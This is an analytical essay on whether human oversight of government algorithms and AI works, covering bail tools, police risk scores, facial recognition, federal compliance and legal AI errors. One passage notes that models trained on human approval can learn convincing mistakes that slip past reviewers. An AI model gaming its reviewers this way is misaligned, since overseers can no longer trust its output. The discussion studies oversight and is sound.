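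Judging the decisions is difficult because nobody can observe what a person required to post bail would have done if released on a signature. The researchers therefore compared randomly assigned groups, which should each contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released without bail. In an invented example with 500 people per group, 300 people are released without bail and commit no new crime when the judge sees the recommendation, compared with 280 when the judge does not. The judge must then have required unnecessary bail from about 20 fewer people in the first group, though nobody can identify them individually.

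Police risk scores are hard to check because no record shows which ones were wrong. A police force could partly solve this by showing officers the score in a random half of cases and measuring whether it made their decisions more or less accurate. But a force might reasonably refuse to hide a score that could save someone's life. Police protection also changes what happens afterwards, which makes it harder to tell whether a decision was accurate.

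In Dane County, the tool's recommendations made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but still went against it in about 30% of cases. An analysis of these disagreements gave no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly.

The judge's discretion still mattered, because if the county had always followed the tool, it would have required unnecessary bail from more people than the judge did. The trial does not show that the tool would have made more mistakes overall, since its harsher recommendations might also have prevented some crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge was clearly better than the tool only if an unnecessary bail requirement is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits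 a new crime.

The finding that the judge restrained the tool fits the third prediction, because a judge has separate information and full authority to disagree. The trial also shows that a human check can be worth having even when the tool adds nothing. The county might have done just as well by keeping the judge and dropping the recommendations. These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final conclusions.

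### Federal agencies and courts

The first federal deadline mainly tested whether agencies would document their safeguards. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact uses, FedScoop found. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy moved some of their uses out of the high-impact category, which exempted those uses from the requirements. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Some of these classifications may be right, but they let agencies comply without improving any check.

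The Department of Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop checked after the deadline. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and search for a biometric match to confirm their identity. Like London's police, agents using the app have the advantage that the person is in front of them and may be able to show a document. Whether that works as a check depends on how agents treat a document that contradicts the app. Completed compliance fields wouldn't show this, so the department would have to count the app's wrong matches and how many of them agents rejected.

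Workload may lead agencies to give up on checks altogether. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring instead. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop. These are two officials' opinions, not measurements, but Rojas described the pressure that the first prediction relies on.

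Lawyers face penalties for failing to check AI output, yet more than 1,500 legal cases have involved material that AI invented, according to *From Process to Evidence*. A lawyer can usually expose an invented citation by looking it up, so many of these failures probably happened because nobody checked, not because checking was difficult. The count doesn't show how often lawyers skip checks, because it leaves out filings in which a lawyer caught the mistake.

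New York's courts responded with a model rule that judges can adopt. It requires anyone filing AI-assisted documents to review them carefully and sign a certification that they did. *From Process to Evidence* argues that courts turned to training, checklists and review duties because they lacked evidence about how often legal AI fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. Without that evidence, a lawyer can't know how much checking is enough.

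### How AI differs from earlier police tools

Most AI tools help the people who are supposed to check them, whereas cameras record the officers who are supposed to turn them on. Camera activation rates may therefore exaggerate how often staff will skip checks on AI, because an officer might leave a camera off to hide misconduct but has no such reason to skip checking a draft report. But staff who use AI to save time have another reason to skip checks. Supervisors' reviews of videos and stop reports are a closer comparison, because the supervisors were not the ones being recorded and still missed a great deal.

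AI can also produce far more output than a police department's cameras or sergeants did. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to check, the agency needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to review them. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Lijo calculates that when experts review every output in it, review time alone limits the gain from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times the normal speed. A faster model can't raise that limit, so as AI improves, an agency can save more by dropping the review.

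As AI improves, its errors may also become too rare for reviewers to stay alert. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, they will find an average of one error per 2,000 outputs. Austin's supervisors called their video inspections redundant because they never found wrongdoing, and reviewers of a very accurate AI system would have more reason to feel the same way. But rarity isn't the only cause of missed errors, since reviewers in New York missed unlawful stops that were fairly common.

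An agency would have to check many outputs to show that a tool no longer needs checking. To show with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example, it would need to audit 352 outputs and find no errors. It would have to repeat the audit for each kind of task, and probably after each major change to the model.

Training may also make some AI errors harder to see. A language model trained on human approval learns to produce whatever reviewers approve, which can include convincing mistakes, much as an officer can learn which phrases get a stop report past the sergeant. The weights in VioGén, by contrast, don't change to suit the officer who reads the score.

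Software can do some of the auditing. Abrams and Choi, for example, trained a model to assess stop reports. Software avoids the boredom and loyalty to colleagues that can weaken human audits. But a model that reviews a document it wrote may miss its own mistakes.

AI reviewers can also be too trusting. Lijo had an AI model check briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the model was told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used one model and explicit instructions about costs, so other AI reviewers may behave differently. The result still suggests that an agency can't fix overtrust just by replacing the human reviewer with an AI.

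### Do oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that human oversight rules can do harm even when agencies follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require. The rules therefore create a false sense of security, which helps governments justify tools they should not use. They also let agencies and vendors blame a tool's failures on the staff who operate it.

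Police use of facial recognition strongly supports this argument. Police departments defended imperfect software by promising a human check, and Detroit's police chief blamed "human error" when that check failed. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the detectives' own comparisons made a weak lead look stronger.

Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to show under Green's proposal that it is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. The American federal rules partly match this proposal because they require testing before deployment and can apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. But agencies largely decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and the rules don't require them to measure how many errors their reviewers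 catch.

One reason to keep human checks is that staff can protect people from a fault nobody foresaw, as workers in Allegheny County did for some families. Testing before deployment might not have caught that fault, because it arose when the live system retrieved the data. A person can also consider facts that no database contains, such as an alibi or fear in a caller's voice. Someone harmed by a wrong decision needs a person with the authority to reverse it. When staff record their disagreements with a tool, they also give its designers evidence of where it fails.

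These benefits are compatible with much of Green's argument, since he objects to relying on oversight that nobody has tested. The disagreement is partly about what governments would do without oversight rules. Removing the human check might stop a dangerous tool if the promise of that check is what makes the tool politically acceptable, but it would only let more errors through if the agency would use the tool anyway. The police record includes evidence for both possibilities. More than 20 American jurisdictions banned police facial recognition, while Montgomery County detectives relied on a match when their department had no policy on the technology.

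An agency could keep its reviewers and still meet Green's main objection if it didn't rely on them until it had measured how many errors they catch. Suppose a tool would make 100 serious errors a year. If tests show that reviewers stop 36% of them, the agency should decide whether 64 errors a year are acceptable. If it has never tested its reviewers, it should decide whether to use the tool as if all 100 errors would get through.
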